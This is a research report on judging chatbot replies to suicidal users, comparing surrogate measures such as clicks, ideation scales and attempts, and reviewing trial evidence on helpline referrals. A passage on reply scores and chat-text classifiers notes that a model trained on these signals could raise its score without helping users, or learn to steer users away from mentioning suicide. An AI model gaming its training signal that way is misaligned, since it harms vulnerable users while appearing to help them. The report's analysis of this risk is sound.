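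Without outcome data, a company can still look for signs that a surrogate might mislead. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. The first is whether the treatment might harm people by a route that bypasses the surrogate, as the dismissive reply does. The second is whether something else, such as willingness to accept help, explains why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated. The third is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in some people while the surrogate affects the outcome in others. For example, a more prominent link might attract many curious users at little risk, while those whom a helpline could help most click no more than before. For a new crisis response, it would be hard to show that any of these three problems is unlikely.

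### Comparing effects across many trials

Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) point out that Prentice's first condition is hard to verify. Researchers must show that no difference in outcome remains between treatments once they account for the surrogate, and a small study can easily miss a real difference. Factors that influence both the surrogate and the outcome can also distort the comparison, according to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*.

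The later approach uses many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. Each trial provides one data point: α, the treatment's effect on the surrogate, and β, its effect on the outcome. Researchers then fit a line through the points:

βᵢ = a + b × αᵢ + errorᵢ

If the points lie close to the line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial can predict the effect on the outcome. The usual measure of fit is R²_trial, which runs from 0 (no linear relationship) to 1 (perfect prediction).

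This trial-level association differs from the individual-level one, which is whether people with worse results on the surrogate also have worse outcomes. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* recommends reporting both, and criticises a protocol that justified a measure of artery stiffness only by its correlation with heart disease and death. According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, agencies that decide which treatments to pay for rank biological plausibility as the weakest evidence, followed by individual-level association, with trial-level association as the strongest.

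R²_trial has no natural cut-off for being good enough, and *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls the German health technology institute's thresholds arbitrary. A more useful figure is the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest effect on the surrogate that would let researchers confidently predict some effect on the outcome. If the threshold were a five-point fall on an ideation scale, for example, researchers could not confidently predict that a reply that lowered scores by two points would affect attempts. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* adds that unless R²_trial is exactly 1, some uncertainty about the outcome remains however large the new trial is.

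The method is harder to apply to clicks and attempts because a click is a yes-or-no event, while researchers usually analyse attempts by the time until they happen. Ge, Shohoudi and colleagues found in *Evaluation of Individual and Trial Level Association Metrics* (2026) that no comprehensive simulation had yet tested how well the standard estimates perform for this combination, which also arises in cancer research. Small numbers of attempts also make the estimates imprecise. A trial with 12 attempts can estimate the treatment's effect only to within a factor of about three in either direction, so even a perfect surrogate would produce widely scattered points.

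### What suicide research has tested

Suicide researchers have examined ideation more directly than any other surrogate. In *Is Suicide Ideation a Surrogate Endpoint for Geriatric Suicide?* (2005), Links, Heisel and Quastel asked whether treatments reduce ideation in older people, and whether reducing it lowers the suicide rate. Of the 208 articles they considered, 19 met their criteria. Six supported ideation as a surrogate, one did not, and 12 had too little information to tell. They called this modest evidence. It is weaker than the six-to-one count suggests, because counting articles doesn't show how large a fall in ideation would be needed to prevent a death.

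*Suicidal Ideation and Suicide Attempts After Direct or Indirect Psychotherapy* (van Ballegooijen, Rawee and colleagues, 2025) combined 147 trials with 11,001 participants. Therapy aimed at suicidal thoughts and behaviour reduced ideation by 0.39 standard deviations and attempts by 28%. Therapy aimed at other problems, such as depression, reduced ideation by 0.30 standard deviations and attempts by 32%. These results are the best argument for using ideation as a surrogate for attempts, since on average treatments that reduced one also reduced the other.

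The agreement is weaker when the results are broken down by type of therapy. Van Eijk, Gilissen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Effectiveness of Individual, Group, Family and Combined Therapy Formats on Suicidality*, analysed 172 trials with 22,440 participants. The results below include 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A relative risk of 0.75 means 25% fewer people attempted suicide.

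| Format | Change in ideation, in standard deviations | Relative risk of an attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual | −0.33 (−0.46 to −0.19) | 0.75 (0.65 to 0.87) |
| Group | −0.39 (−0.60 to −0.18) | 0.92 (0.40 to 2.15) |
| Family | −0.15 (−0.34 to 0.04) | 0.81 (0.44 to 1.50) |
| Individual and group | −0.33 (−0.69 to 0.03) | 0.42 (0.27 to 0.67) |
| Individual and family | −0.43 (−1.21 to 0.35) | 0.59 (0.36 to 0.96) |

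Individual therapy had the same average effect on ideation with or without group sessions, but the reduction in attempts was 25% without them and 58% with them. A simple correlation across the five pairs of ideation and attempt results gives an R² of about 0.04. This is weak evidence against using ideation as a substitute, because several of the intervals are very wide and the results for ideation and attempts often came from different trials. Most of the trials also had a high risk of bias, partly because participants knew which treatment they were getting and reported their own symptoms.

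No published analysis seems to plot each trial's effect on attempts against its effect on ideation. Doing so would be inexpensive, since most of van Eijk and colleagues' data are public.

Data would still be scarce, because many trials never measure attempts. *Assessment of suicidality in trials of psychological interventions for depression* covered 469 trials, of which 251 excluded people judged to be at risk of suicide and only 45 assessed suicide. *Efficacy of interventions for suicide and self-injury in children and adolescents* found 126 yes-or-no results for suicidal ideation, 53 for attempts and six for deaths. Trials of newer treatments have the same gap. In *Effect of psilocybin therapy on suicidal ideation, attempts, and deaths*, ideation fell slightly across seven trials, but none specifically reported attempts.

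Some apparent disagreements between results for ideation and behaviour come from imprecise estimates. Yao and McCall (2023), in *Designing Clinical Trials to Assess the Impact of Pharmacological Treatment*, cite a meta-analysis in which dialectical behaviour therapy had a statistically significant effect on self-directed violence but not on ideation. The two estimated reductions were almost identical, at 0.24 and 0.25 standard deviations, but the confidence interval for ideation was wider.

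### Depression scores as a surrogate

Depression predicts suicidal behaviour, so a company might measure whether a crisis response improves users' mood. *Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior With Antidepressant Treatment* (Gibbons, Brown and colleagues, 2012) reanalysed 41 trials of the antidepressants fluoxetine and venlafaxine, using weekly data on 9,185 patients. In adults, the drugs reduced both depression and suicidal thoughts and behaviour. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a treatment's effect on one outcome comes from its effect on another, suggested that the improvement in depression explained the fall in suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

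In young people, fluoxetine improved depression compared with placebo, and those with more severe depression were at greater risk, but the drug did not reduce suicidal thoughts and behaviour. So depression scores looked like a good surrogate in adults but a misleading one in youths, even for the same drug. *Effects of antidepressants on suicidal thoughts and behavior differ by age group*, a US government summary, reports one possible explanation from the researchers: traits such as impulsive aggression matter more in young people.

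The results for young people and for adults are both uncertain. Only four of the trials, with 708 patients, were in young people, so they could have missed a benefit. In adults, the questions about suicide came mostly from depression rating scales, so a general improvement in how patients answered may have affected both the depression and suicide scores. Yao and McCall also describe two trials in which esketamine improved adults' depression scores but made no significant difference to the severity of their suicidality.

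An earlier analysis by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pointed towards harm. Across 24 antidepressant trials in about 4,400 young people, it found suicidal ideation or behaviour in about 4% of those on the drugs and 2% of those on placebo, according to *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants*. Nobody in those trials died by suicide, so the FDA's warning about antidepressants for young people also relied on a surrogate, but one much closer to suicide than a depression score is.

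### Candidate measures for chatbots

The table lists six measures that a chatbot company could use, starting with the one furthest from a death.

| Measure | What it leaves open | Evidence that would validate it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score for the reply | How the user reacts | Randomised comparisons in which better-scoring replies lead to fewer attempts |
| Referral shown | Whether anyone uses it | Comparisons with no referral in which showing one lowers attempts |
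| Click | Whether the user reaches anyone, and what happens to people who don't click | Comparisons in which replies that raise clicks also lower attempts among all flagged users |
| Contact made | Whether the contact helps | Comparisons in which replies that produce more contacts also lower attempts |
| Change in ideation | Whether behaviour changes too | Comparisons in which larger falls in ideation go with larger falls in attempts |
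| Attempt | Whether deaths change too | Trials large enough to compare effects on attempts with effects on deaths |

Reply scores are the cheapest to collect, and developers can get them before any user sees the reply. But when developers also use the scores to train the model, the model changes in whatever way raises the score, whether or not that helps users. CAST had a similar problem because it enrolled patients in whom the drugs had improved the surrogate. A score might predict users' outcomes well across existing models but stop doing so for a model trained to raise it.

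The share of users who see a referral is mainly useful for checking that a product works as intended. A company can raise it to 100% with a simple rule, and then it can't be used to compare replies. Clicks depend on users, but more activity doesn't necessarily mean more benefit. In *Adherence and efficacy outcomes in young Australians with suicidal ideation*, a self-help app reduced ideation more than a sham app did at two later follow-ups, but adding a strategy to keep people engaged with the app made no further difference to ideation.

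Contact with a helpline is closer to the outcome, and a later section covers trials of helplines, which provide evidence on whether contact helps. But contacts can also increase for a bad reason, because a reply that made users more distressed might lead more of them to call.

Unlike these four measures, change in ideation can detect a benefit to someone who never contacts anybody, and harm to someone who ignores the link. In the worked example, asking all 20,000 users about suicidal thoughts a week later, rather than only those who clicked, might have revealed that the non-clickers were doing worse.

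A study of suicidal ideation also needs far fewer people than a study of attempts. *Digital Interventions for Symptoms of Borderline Personality Disorder* pooled 18 studies of digital programmes for suicidal ideation and found an average reduction of 0.13 standard deviations. A trial could detect an effect that size with about 930 people in each group. However, a third of participants in the wider set of 20 studies provided no data after treatment, and people who stop responding may be the ones doing worst. The next section discusses the separate problem of how accurate ideation scales are.

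If the aim is to prevent deaths, attempts are themselves a substitute measure. Yao and McCall describe a trial of two antipsychotic drugs in which fewer people attempted suicide on clozapine than on olanzapine (34 versus 55), but more died by suicide (five versus three). Eight deaths are too few to show that clozapine's effect on deaths really differed from its effect on attempts. A chatbot response that prevented attempts would be worth having even if its effect on deaths remained unknown, because attempts also matter in their own right.

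Validating substitute measures against attempts would be a large project. If a company ran 20 randomised comparisons of different replies, each would need 630 attempts to detect a 20% reduction. At the assumed rate of 3% a year, the company would need to follow about 1.7 million flagged users in total, for three months each. It could then use the best substitute measure to evaluate similar changes later.

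Validating each measure only against the next one would be easier but less reliable. Replies with better scores might lead to more clicks, and more clicks to more contacts, even if better replies had no effect on contacts. This could happen if the people who clicked because of a better reply were not the people whose clicks lead to calls.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Companies have to choose a crisis response now, and without any substitute measure they would be guessing. If a better reply is available, waiting for data on suicide or attempts leaves users with a worse one in the meantime.

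Suppose a trial shows that a new reply reduces ideation, and that this result implies an 80% chance that the reply prevents 20 attempts a month among a company's users and a 20% chance that it causes 20 more. Releasing it would prevent 12 attempts a month on average, so waiting a year for a trial of attempts would mean failing to prevent 144. But if the company releases the reply and stops checking, there is a 20% chance that it causes 240 extra attempts every year. Giving the reply to a random half of users for that year would still prevent 72 attempts on average, and would begin to show whether the reply prevents attempts or causes them.

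The argument depends on the 80% figure. At 50%, the expected benefit of early release is zero, and below 50%, early release is expected to do harm. No one has the trial-level evidence to estimate this percentage for chatbot replies. Ideation is probably a more reliable substitute measure than clicks because of the psychotherapy results, though those trials tested whole courses of therapy.

A company can withdraw a reply on weaker surrogate evidence than it would need to release one, provided a safer alternative is available. If a new reply raised suicidal ideation across all flagged users, the company could return to the old one without waiting for attempts to rise. The FDA similarly warned about antidepressants before any young person in its trials had died by suicide.

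## What suicidal ideation scales can and cannot show

When a trial measures suicidal ideation instead of attempts, its results depend on the questions participants answer. Researchers mostly use a few standard scales, which cover different topics and time periods.

| Instrument | What it covers | Period | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), severity | Most serious type of thought, from a wish to be dead to a plan with intent | Lifetime at first, then since the last visit | 0 (none) to 5 |
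| C-SSRS, intensity | Frequency, duration, controllability, deterrents and reasons | As above | Five items, up to 25 in total |
| Beck Scale for Suicide Ideation | 19 items on the wish to live or die, plans and deterrents | Past week | 0 to 2 per item, up to 38 in total |
| Item 9 of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire | Thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself | Past two weeks | 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day) |
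| Suicidal Ideation Attributes Scale (SIDAS) | Frequency, control, closeness to an attempt, distress and interference with daily life | Past month | 0 to 10 per item, up to 50 in total |

Item 9 of the PHQ-9 and the C-SSRS severity scale can rank the same two people in opposite orders. Someone who wishes every day to be dead, but has no thought of acting on it, scores 3 out of 3 on item 9 and 1 out of 5 on C-SSRS severity. Someone who made a plan and intended to act on it, but only on a single evening, scores at most 1 on item 9 and 5 on C-SSRS severity. A chatbot reply that helped only one of them might look effective on one scale and ineffective on the other.

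The period a scale covers also matters. The SIDAS covers the past month, so if a company sent it to users a week after a crisis reply, about three-quarters of that period would fall before the reply, and even a very good reply could change only part of the answer. The Beck scale, which covers the past week, would suit a one-week follow-up better.

The C-SSRS is the closest thing to a standard, partly because of drug regulation. The FDA's *Suicidal Ideation and Behavior* (2012), guidance for drug trials, recommends questioning every participant at the start and at each visit. It sorts the answers into 11 categories: five of ideation, five of suicidal behaviour, and self-injury without suicidal intent. The C-SSRS sorts answers into these categories directly. Its screening questions take a minute or two when someone has nothing to report, and a self-completed electronic version took an average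 of three and a half minutes in such cases.

The FDA still labels the guidance a draft, and it isn't binding. It addresses whether a drug causes suicidal thoughts rather than whether an intervention reduces them. Columbia University's *Scoring and Data Analysis Guide for Clinical Trials* also focuses on safety and leaves specific advice on measuring benefits to a separate document. A company that wanted to show that a new reply reduces ideation would have to decide for itself which C-SSRS score to use and how large a drop matters. It would also usually have only the user's answers, whereas the FDA doesn't consider a C-SSRS assessment complete until the interviewer has taken account of other available sources, such as family members and hospital records.

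### Who goes on to die

*Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 studies of about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. People who had expressed suicidal ideation had 3.41 times the odds of dying by suicide compared with those who had not. Results varied so much between studies that the odds ratio in a new study could plausibly fall anywhere from 0.42 to 28.

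As a test for later suicide, expressed ideation had a sensitivity of 41%, so about six in ten people who died by suicide had not expressed ideation when assessed. Its specificity was 86%. The positive predictive value was 1.7% over an average of nine years, so more than 98 of every 100 people who expressed ideation did not die by suicide in that time.

Chatbot users probably resemble the general population more than they resemble psychiatric patients. In the 13 non-psychiatric studies, 22% of the people who later died by suicide had been counted as having suicidal ideation (the sensitivity), compared with 46% among psychiatric patients. In nine non-psychiatric studies that followed people over time, 0.3% of those with ideation died by suicide (the positive predictive value), compared with 3.9% among psychiatric patients. Sensitivity differs partly because, when more people are counted as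 having ideation, they include more of those who later die. The proportion of people counted as having ideation explained 58% of the variation in sensitivity between studies on its own.

*Suicidal ideation and subsequent completed suicide in both psychiatric and non-psychiatric populations* (Hubers, Moaddine and colleagues, 2016) estimated the risk over a shorter period. Among non-psychiatric participants who had expressed ideation, 0.26% died by suicide in the first year, compared with 0.05% of those who had not. The 0.26% figure is close to the 0.3% a year assumed for flagged users in the earlier sample-size table. But it comes from only six studies and could be anywhere from 0.10% to 0.73%, and the rate among flagged users would be lower if most of them were flagged by mistake.

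A response that starts only when a user expresses suicidal ideation can't prevent the deaths of people who never express it. If 22% of the users who would otherwise die by suicide tell the chatbot about their suicidal thoughts, and the crisis response prevents a fifth of the deaths among them, it prevents 4.4% of all suicides among users. Improving the response could never raise this above 22%. A company might prevent more deaths by also offering help to users who describe severe distress without mentioning suicide, though this would cause many more false alarms.

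The true ceiling for chatbots might be higher than 22%. Most of the studies asked about ideation once, often years before the death, and McHugh and colleagues note that ideation probably emerged later in many people who had initially reported none. Someone who uses a chatbot every week has more chances to disclose it. But timing doesn't seem to fully explain the low figure. Hubers and colleagues cite research finding that only 22% of people who saw a health professional in the last four weeks of their lives expressed suicidal intent.

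Some people who don't report suicidal ideation may be hiding it, and they may tell a chatbot what they hide from a clinician. *Don't Miss the Moment* (Kivelä, van der Does and colleagues, 2022), a review of 23 studies that questioned people through their phones or similar devices, suggests that people may disclose sensitive matters more readily when they don't have to face a researcher. More participants reported ideation this way than on conventional questionnaires. But they were answering direct questions in a study they had agreed to join, so this is only indirect evidence about what people tell a chatbot unprompted. To settle the question, researchers would need to know what people who died by suicide had written to chatbots beforehand.

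Studies of the C-SSRS have mostly looked at attempts rather than deaths. Across 17 studies, each extra point on the severity scale was associated with 46% higher odds of a later attempt (odds ratio 1.46, confidence interval 1.29 to 1.65). Past suicidal behaviour had an odds ratio of 3.14 across eight studies, about the same as a three-point difference in severity. That figure may be too high, because the results showed signs of publication bias.

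The odds ratio for intensity was only 1.11 per point, but the intensity scale has many more points than the severity scale, so the low ratio doesn't make intensity a weaker predictor. If each point on a scale multiplies the odds by the same factor, going from 1 to 5 on severity multiplies them by about 4.5, while going from 5 to 25 on intensity multiplies them by about 8.

One systematic search found 28 longitudinal C-SSRS studies, only two of which examined deaths by suicide. Among 18,684 adults in Sweden, more severe ideation was associated with a higher rate of suicide (hazard ratio 1.3), as was past suicidal behaviour (2.6). The scale also predicted deaths within a week and within a month, which are closer to the period a crisis response is meant to affect. Among 92,643 adults in the United States, the odds ratio for more intense ideation was 5.1, but with a wide confidence interval (1.3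 to 19.9). Both studies took place in emergency departments, so their results may not apply to people using a chatbot at home.

### Measuring change with a poor predictor

A suicidal ideation scale that can't identify who will die may still show whether a treatment reduces ideation on average. Similarly, a thermometer can show whether a drug lowers fever, even though temperature is a poor guide to which flu patients will die. Ideation scales predict suicide poorly mainly because suicide is rare and has many causes besides current ideation. A trial of ideation only has to compare the average scores of two groups, and random errors in individual answers largely cancel out in an average.

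Random errors in a scale's scores increase the number of participants a trial needs. A scale's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. A trial using a scale with reliability r needs about 1/r times as many participants as it would with an error-free scale, so a reliability of 0.5 roughly doubles the number.

Answers that simply sort people into "ideation" and "no ideation" have a similar problem. If the errors are equally common in both groups, then:

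observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Suppose 40% of users still have suicidal thoughts after the old reply and 30% after the new one, and a single question detects these thoughts with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The survey would find 38% and 31%. The measured benefit would be seven points instead of ten, so the trial would need about twice as many people to detect it.

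Single questions are especially prone to such errors. Item 9 combines thoughts of death with thoughts of self-injury, so someone who self-injures without wanting to die can answer yes. It also does not distinguish passive thoughts from a plan. McHugh and colleagues found an odds ratio for suicide of 8.51 in four studies of people with suicide plans and 3.01 in two studies of people with a wish to die. If a reply helped users give up their plans but they still had passive thoughts just as often, their answers to item 9 might not change.

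A larger trial can overcome random errors, but if errors are more common after one reply than after the other, it will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong difference.

### Thoughts that change within hours

Suicidal ideation can rise and fall several times in a day. Researchers study this with ecological momentary assessment, in which a phone prompts people to rate their thoughts during daily life. *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors* (Kleiman, Turner and colleagues, 2017) followed 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year. For 28 days, they received four prompts a day, four to eight hours apart. In 29% of ratings, ideation was at least one standard deviation higher or lower than in the previous rating. A second study, of 36 psychiatric inpatients, found almost the same share.

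Even prompts a few hours apart may miss short periods of suicidal thinking. Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking*, asked 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts to complete both ordinary prompts and bursts of surveys ten minutes apart. Periods of elevated suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. The estimated duration of severe desire to die was 9.5 hours using the ordinary prompts alone, but 1.4 hours when the bursts were included. Of the 31 participants who ever reported high suicidal intent, six did so only during a burst.

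Suicidal ideation fluctuates less in some groups. In *Variability and Influencing Factors of Suicidal Ideation in Adolescents* (2026), 42% of the variation in ideation came from changes within the same person and 58% from lasting differences between people. Kleiman and colleagues recruited people with a recent attempt or a hospital admission, whose suicidal thoughts may be less stable than those of most chatbot users.

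*Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior among primary care patients* (Bryan, 2023) describes risk that rises quickly before someone acts. A low score on Monday is therefore weak evidence that the person will be safe on Thursday night. If a chatbot's reply helped someone through one dangerous hour and changed nothing else, a survey the following week could miss the benefit.

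Many ratings are also at the bottom of the scale, where they cannot improve. Coppersmith and colleagues recruited only people who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week, yet 74% of them rated their suicidal intent as zero more often than they gave any other rating. If researchers ask users once, at a random moment, how they feel "right now", they will often find no suicidal intent that a chatbot's response could reduce.

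Averaging several ratings gives a more reliable measure of someone's usual level of ideation. By the adolescents' figures, a single rating has a reliability of 0.58. If the swings are independent of one another, the average of five ratings has a reliability of 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.42/5), or about 0.87, and a trial using five ratings would need about a third fewer participants than a trial using one. But each extra survey adds to the burden on participants, and those in the studies that Kivelä and colleagues reviewed typically answered only about 70% of prompts, so how they felt at the other times is unknown.

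### Falling scores after a crisis

People who write to a chatbot in a crisis are often near their worst, so most will feel better a week later whatever the chatbot replied. Statisticians call this regression to the mean: extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. If a person's ratings vary equally around the same average at both times, then:

expected later score = average + ρ × (first score − average)

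Here ρ is the correlation between the two ratings. Suppose users' ratings on a ten-point scale have a mean of 3, a standard deviation of 2.5, and a correlation of 0.5 between ratings a week apart. A user who writes to the chatbot when their rating is 8 would be expected to score 5.5 a week later, even if the chatbot had no effect. That fall is one standard deviation, more than twice the average effect of the psychotherapies for suicidal thoughts in the previous section.

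Before-and-after comparisons can mislead when there is no control group. *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking* (van Spijker, Werner-Seidler and colleagues, 2018) reports an Australian trial that randomised 418 adults with suicidal thoughts to a six-week online programme or to a course on healthy living, with modules on skin care and dental health. The main outcome was the intensity of suicidal thoughts, measured with the C-SSRS. Across both groups, scores fell by 0.56 standard deviations after six weeks and by 0.77 after a year. That fall alone would have made the programme look successful, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant at any point.

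Regression to the mean probably explains only part of the fall. Some participants may have had other care or recovered naturally, and both groups had access to a telephone counselling service. The trial was smaller than planned, so it could have missed a modest benefit. However, the programme group started with more intense ideation, so its scores had further to fall, which should have made the programme look more effective than it was.

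Random assignment deals with this problem because both groups are equally likely to improve on their own. Without it, comparing users who received a crisis response with users who did not could make the response look effective just because it went to people at a worse moment.

### When the measurement depends on the reply

Even with random assignment, the reply users receive can change how they answer the survey, for example by leading some to conceal suicidal thoughts. Suppose one reply comes with an alert to a parent, and 40% of the teenagers in each group still have suicidal thoughts a week later. If 80% of those who saw the ordinary reply admit it, but only 60% of those whose parents received an alert do, the survey will show ideation in 32% of the first group and 24% of the second. The alert will seem to have reduced ideation by a quarter.

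The wording of the question can also encourage people to hide their thoughts. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* cites earlier research showing that the way doctors phrase questions biases patients' answers. A question such as "You're not having any suicidal thoughts, are you?" invites a denial. Asking both groups the same questions removes this source of difference between them, and sending the questions separately from the chatbot may help users feel freer to answer. Neither step helps if users believe that an honest answer will trigger another alert.

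The questions themselves might change how people feel, but most evidence suggests that they do no lasting harm. Kivelä and colleagues found no sign that repeated questions systematically worsened mood or ideation. *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment* likewise found no trend in ideation as participants answered more prompts. The participants' average score on the Beck scale fell from 16.40 to 15.05 over the study, but without a comparison group it is unclear whether the questions contributed to the drop.

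Some people may react differently from the average, however. In interviews for *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments* (2026), some people at high risk reported that the prompts intensified or even triggered their suicidal thoughts. The effect faded within a few hours, and nobody reported that it influenced their plans or behaviour. By contrast, *Research on the pathophysiology, treatment, and prevention of suicide* reports that discussing suicide often reduces distress and suicidal thoughts. If a questionnaire has that effect, it helps both groups and could leave less for a good reply to improve. A company could test for this by giving the first questionnaire to only a random half of each group.

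Participants' answers on these scales can also lead to them getting extra help. In the Australian trial, a high enough score on the C-SSRS set off a safety procedure, and the telephone counselling service called 59 of the 207 people in the programme group and 37 of the 211 in the comparison group. Such procedures are hard to avoid when participants may be in danger, but they give more help to whichever group is doing worse. This narrows the difference between the groups, so a harmful chatbot reply would look safer than it is.

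Dropout may be the most serious of these problems. Two-thirds of the participants in the Australian trial had stopped answering within a year. At the start, those who dropped out had been more depressed and anxious and had reported more suicidal behaviour than those who stayed. Similar numbers left each group, which is reassuring, but the people who left one group may still have differed from those who left the other.

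Suppose a company sends a survey to 1,000 users one week after each of two chatbot replies, and 400 in each group still have suicidal thoughts. After the first reply, 60% of users answer, whether or not they have such thoughts. The second reply discourages users who still have suicidal thoughts from answering, so only 40% of them do, compared with 60% of the others.

| | First reply | Second reply |
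| --- | --- | --- |
| Users with suicidal thoughts who answer | 240 | 160 |
| Users without suicidal thoughts who answer | 360 | 360 |
| Ideation among those who answer | 40% | 31% |
| Possible range if missing users could have any answer | 24% to 64% | 16% to 64% |

The second reply appears to reduce ideation by nine percentage points, although it has no effect. The ranges in the last row overlap so much that the survey can't show which reply is better without assumptions about the people who didn't answer. Statistical methods that fill in missing answers also rely on such assumptions. It is better to get more users to respond and to check whether those who stopped answering had attempted suicide or died.

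### Reading ideation from chat text

A company could estimate ideation from what users write instead of surveying them. This would cover far more people, but it relies on users raising the subject. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* (2026) tested language models that estimated people's mental health from their written answers. A version using fewer questions was accurate overall but tended to miss suicidality. Adding a direct question about suicide improved it significantly. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the psychotherapists who provided the benchmark had assessed each person's suicidality just before judging their need for support.

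The FDA had a similar problem with its early analyses of antidepressant trials, which classified events after the fact. The trials had not been designed to look for suicidal thoughts, which may be why the agency found relatively few cases, with incomplete descriptions. Its guidance therefore recommends asking every participant directly instead of waiting for people to volunteer the information. Analyzing chat logs is closer to the FDA's earlier method than to asking directly.

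Measuring suicidal ideation from users' messages has a further weakness in a trial of crisis responses, because the chatbot's reply influences what the user writes next. Suppose that 1,000 users in each group still have suicidal thoughts. In one group, the chatbot asks about these thoughts and continues the conversation, and 600 users describe them explicitly. In the other, it gives a phone number and ends the conversation, and only 200 users mention suicide again. Even a classifier that made no errors would detect ideation in three times as many users in the first group, although the same number in each group have suicidal thoughts. Training a model to reduce ideation in users' messages could therefore produce one that steers people away from the subject.

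Users who felt dismissed by a chatbot may not confide in it again, so a classifier that reads their messages could miss suicidal thoughts even in a new conversation. Text could still help researchers find people to survey, or follow changes in detail among users who have also agreed to answer direct questions. California already requires operators of companion chatbots to use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, so companies have a reason to find out how accurately text measures it. Before using text to compare two replies, they would need to check the classifier's estimates against a questionnaire separately for each reply, because a classifier with good overall accuracy could still miss suicidal thoughts more often after one reply than after the other.

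## Whether people use the helplines they are shown, and whether helplines help

A helpline referral prevents suicide attempts mainly by getting people to contact a helpline when they otherwise wouldn't have, and that contact then has to lower their risk. Researchers have tested whether referrals increase contact in randomised trials, though apparently not inside any of the large general-purpose chatbots. Evidence on whether contact lowers risk comes mostly from people who called, without a comparison group of similar people who didn't.

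### The Koko trial

Koko was an app where anonymous users, mostly teenagers and young adults, posted about stressful situations and other users helped them see things differently. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) tested whether a short automated message could persuade more Koko users in crisis to contact a crisis service. Morris co-founded Koko, which was then a for-profit company.

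Koko randomly assigned 39,450 people to one of two versions of its app as they signed up in August and September 2017. Its terms of service allowed research. Of these people, 1,580 later wrote a post that Koko's classifiers, with help from human moderators, labelled as a possible crisis. The analysis covers only this group, 775 with the new version and 805 with the ordinary one. Leaving out everyone else doesn't bias the comparison, because the two versions were identical until Koko flagged a post.

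All 1,580 people saw a list of crisis services. Those given the ordinary version then carried on using the app. The new version asked people to say honestly how likely they were to try the services. About a fifth answered "very likely" and were shown nothing more. The others could pick a reason for their reluctance from a menu and read a two- or three-sentence response. The most common reasons were that they just wanted to chat (53%), that they didn't want anyone to call the police (43%) and that their thoughts were too intense (31%). Those worried about the police could read that fewer than 1% of calls lead to an emergency intervention.

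In an earlier survey, 13% of users said that they weren't really in danger or could cope alone. The researchers deliberately left this common reason off the menu because Koko had no way to check whether a particular user was wrong, and they thought that contradicting people might put them off.

Five hours later, the app asked users whether they had tried any of the services. 652 people (41.3%) responded, typically about 11 hours after seeing the list. Among those who responded, 48.9% of the message group and 39.8% of the comparison group said they had, a relative increase of 23% (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%).

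"Trying" a service could mean anything from a glance at a website to a long conversation. Among users who told Koko it had flagged them by mistake, 41% still said they had tried a service. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that some of these people were in crisis and had hidden it. Another possibility is that many users said yes after doing very little. Use of the suicide hotline was almost the same in the two groups, at 5.2% and 4.6%. Most of the difference between the groups came from a text line and from people who did not identify the service they had used.

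The trial also can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the question before it. Only the message group had to say how likely they were to seek help. Answering may have prompted some people to seek help and made others feel they ought to say they had. People who read more of the advice were no more likely to report using a service, which is weak evidence that the advice itself was not responsible.

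### The Dutch trial

*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar message on the website of the Netherlands' national suicide prevention helpline. About 3,800 people a month take the site's anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts. About 70% score in the severe range, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

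The researchers randomised 1,222 people who had severe scores and had not said they were very likely to make contact. Everyone chose a reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. The message group (610 people) then read a reply tailored to that reason, with quotations from a person who had sought help and from two counsellors. The comparison group (612 people) read the site's general advice. At the end, everyone chose between an "exit" button and a "helpline" button.

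Of those who finished, 33.1% of the message group and 35.7% of the comparison group chose the helpline. The odds ratio was 0.87 (0.64 to 1.18), so the message could have made contact somewhat more or less likely. But the message group rated their likelihood of contacting the helpline later at 2.78 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.55 in the comparison group, a statistically significant difference. The helpline is anonymous, so the researchers could not find out who called later.

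The rate of clicking through to the helpline was far higher in both groups than the site's usual rate of under 10%, even though the trial had excluded those keenest to call. Asking people why they were reluctant, or ending with a choice between two buttons, may have made more difference than the wording of the advice. People who volunteer for a study may also be more willing to click than ordinary visitors.

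### Why the two trials disagree

Chance is a possible explanation but not a very likely one. If both messages had the same true relative effect, results this far apart would occur only about 3% of the time.

One difference between the trials is that both Dutch groups had to think about their reasons for not seeking help, while in the Koko trial only the message group did. If thinking about those reasons prompts people to act and the advice adds little, we would expect the groups to differ in the Koko trial but not in the Dutch one.

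The trials also measured different outcomes. The Dutch trial recorded whether people clicked immediately, so someone who left the page and called that night would count as not using the link. Koko's follow-up question could capture later use, but it relied on self-report. Across the two trials, the message group did better on both self-reported measures but no better on the one action that the researchers recorded directly. The messages may work after a delay, or they may change what people say without changing what they do. Researchers could use a helpline's own records to distinguish these explanations.

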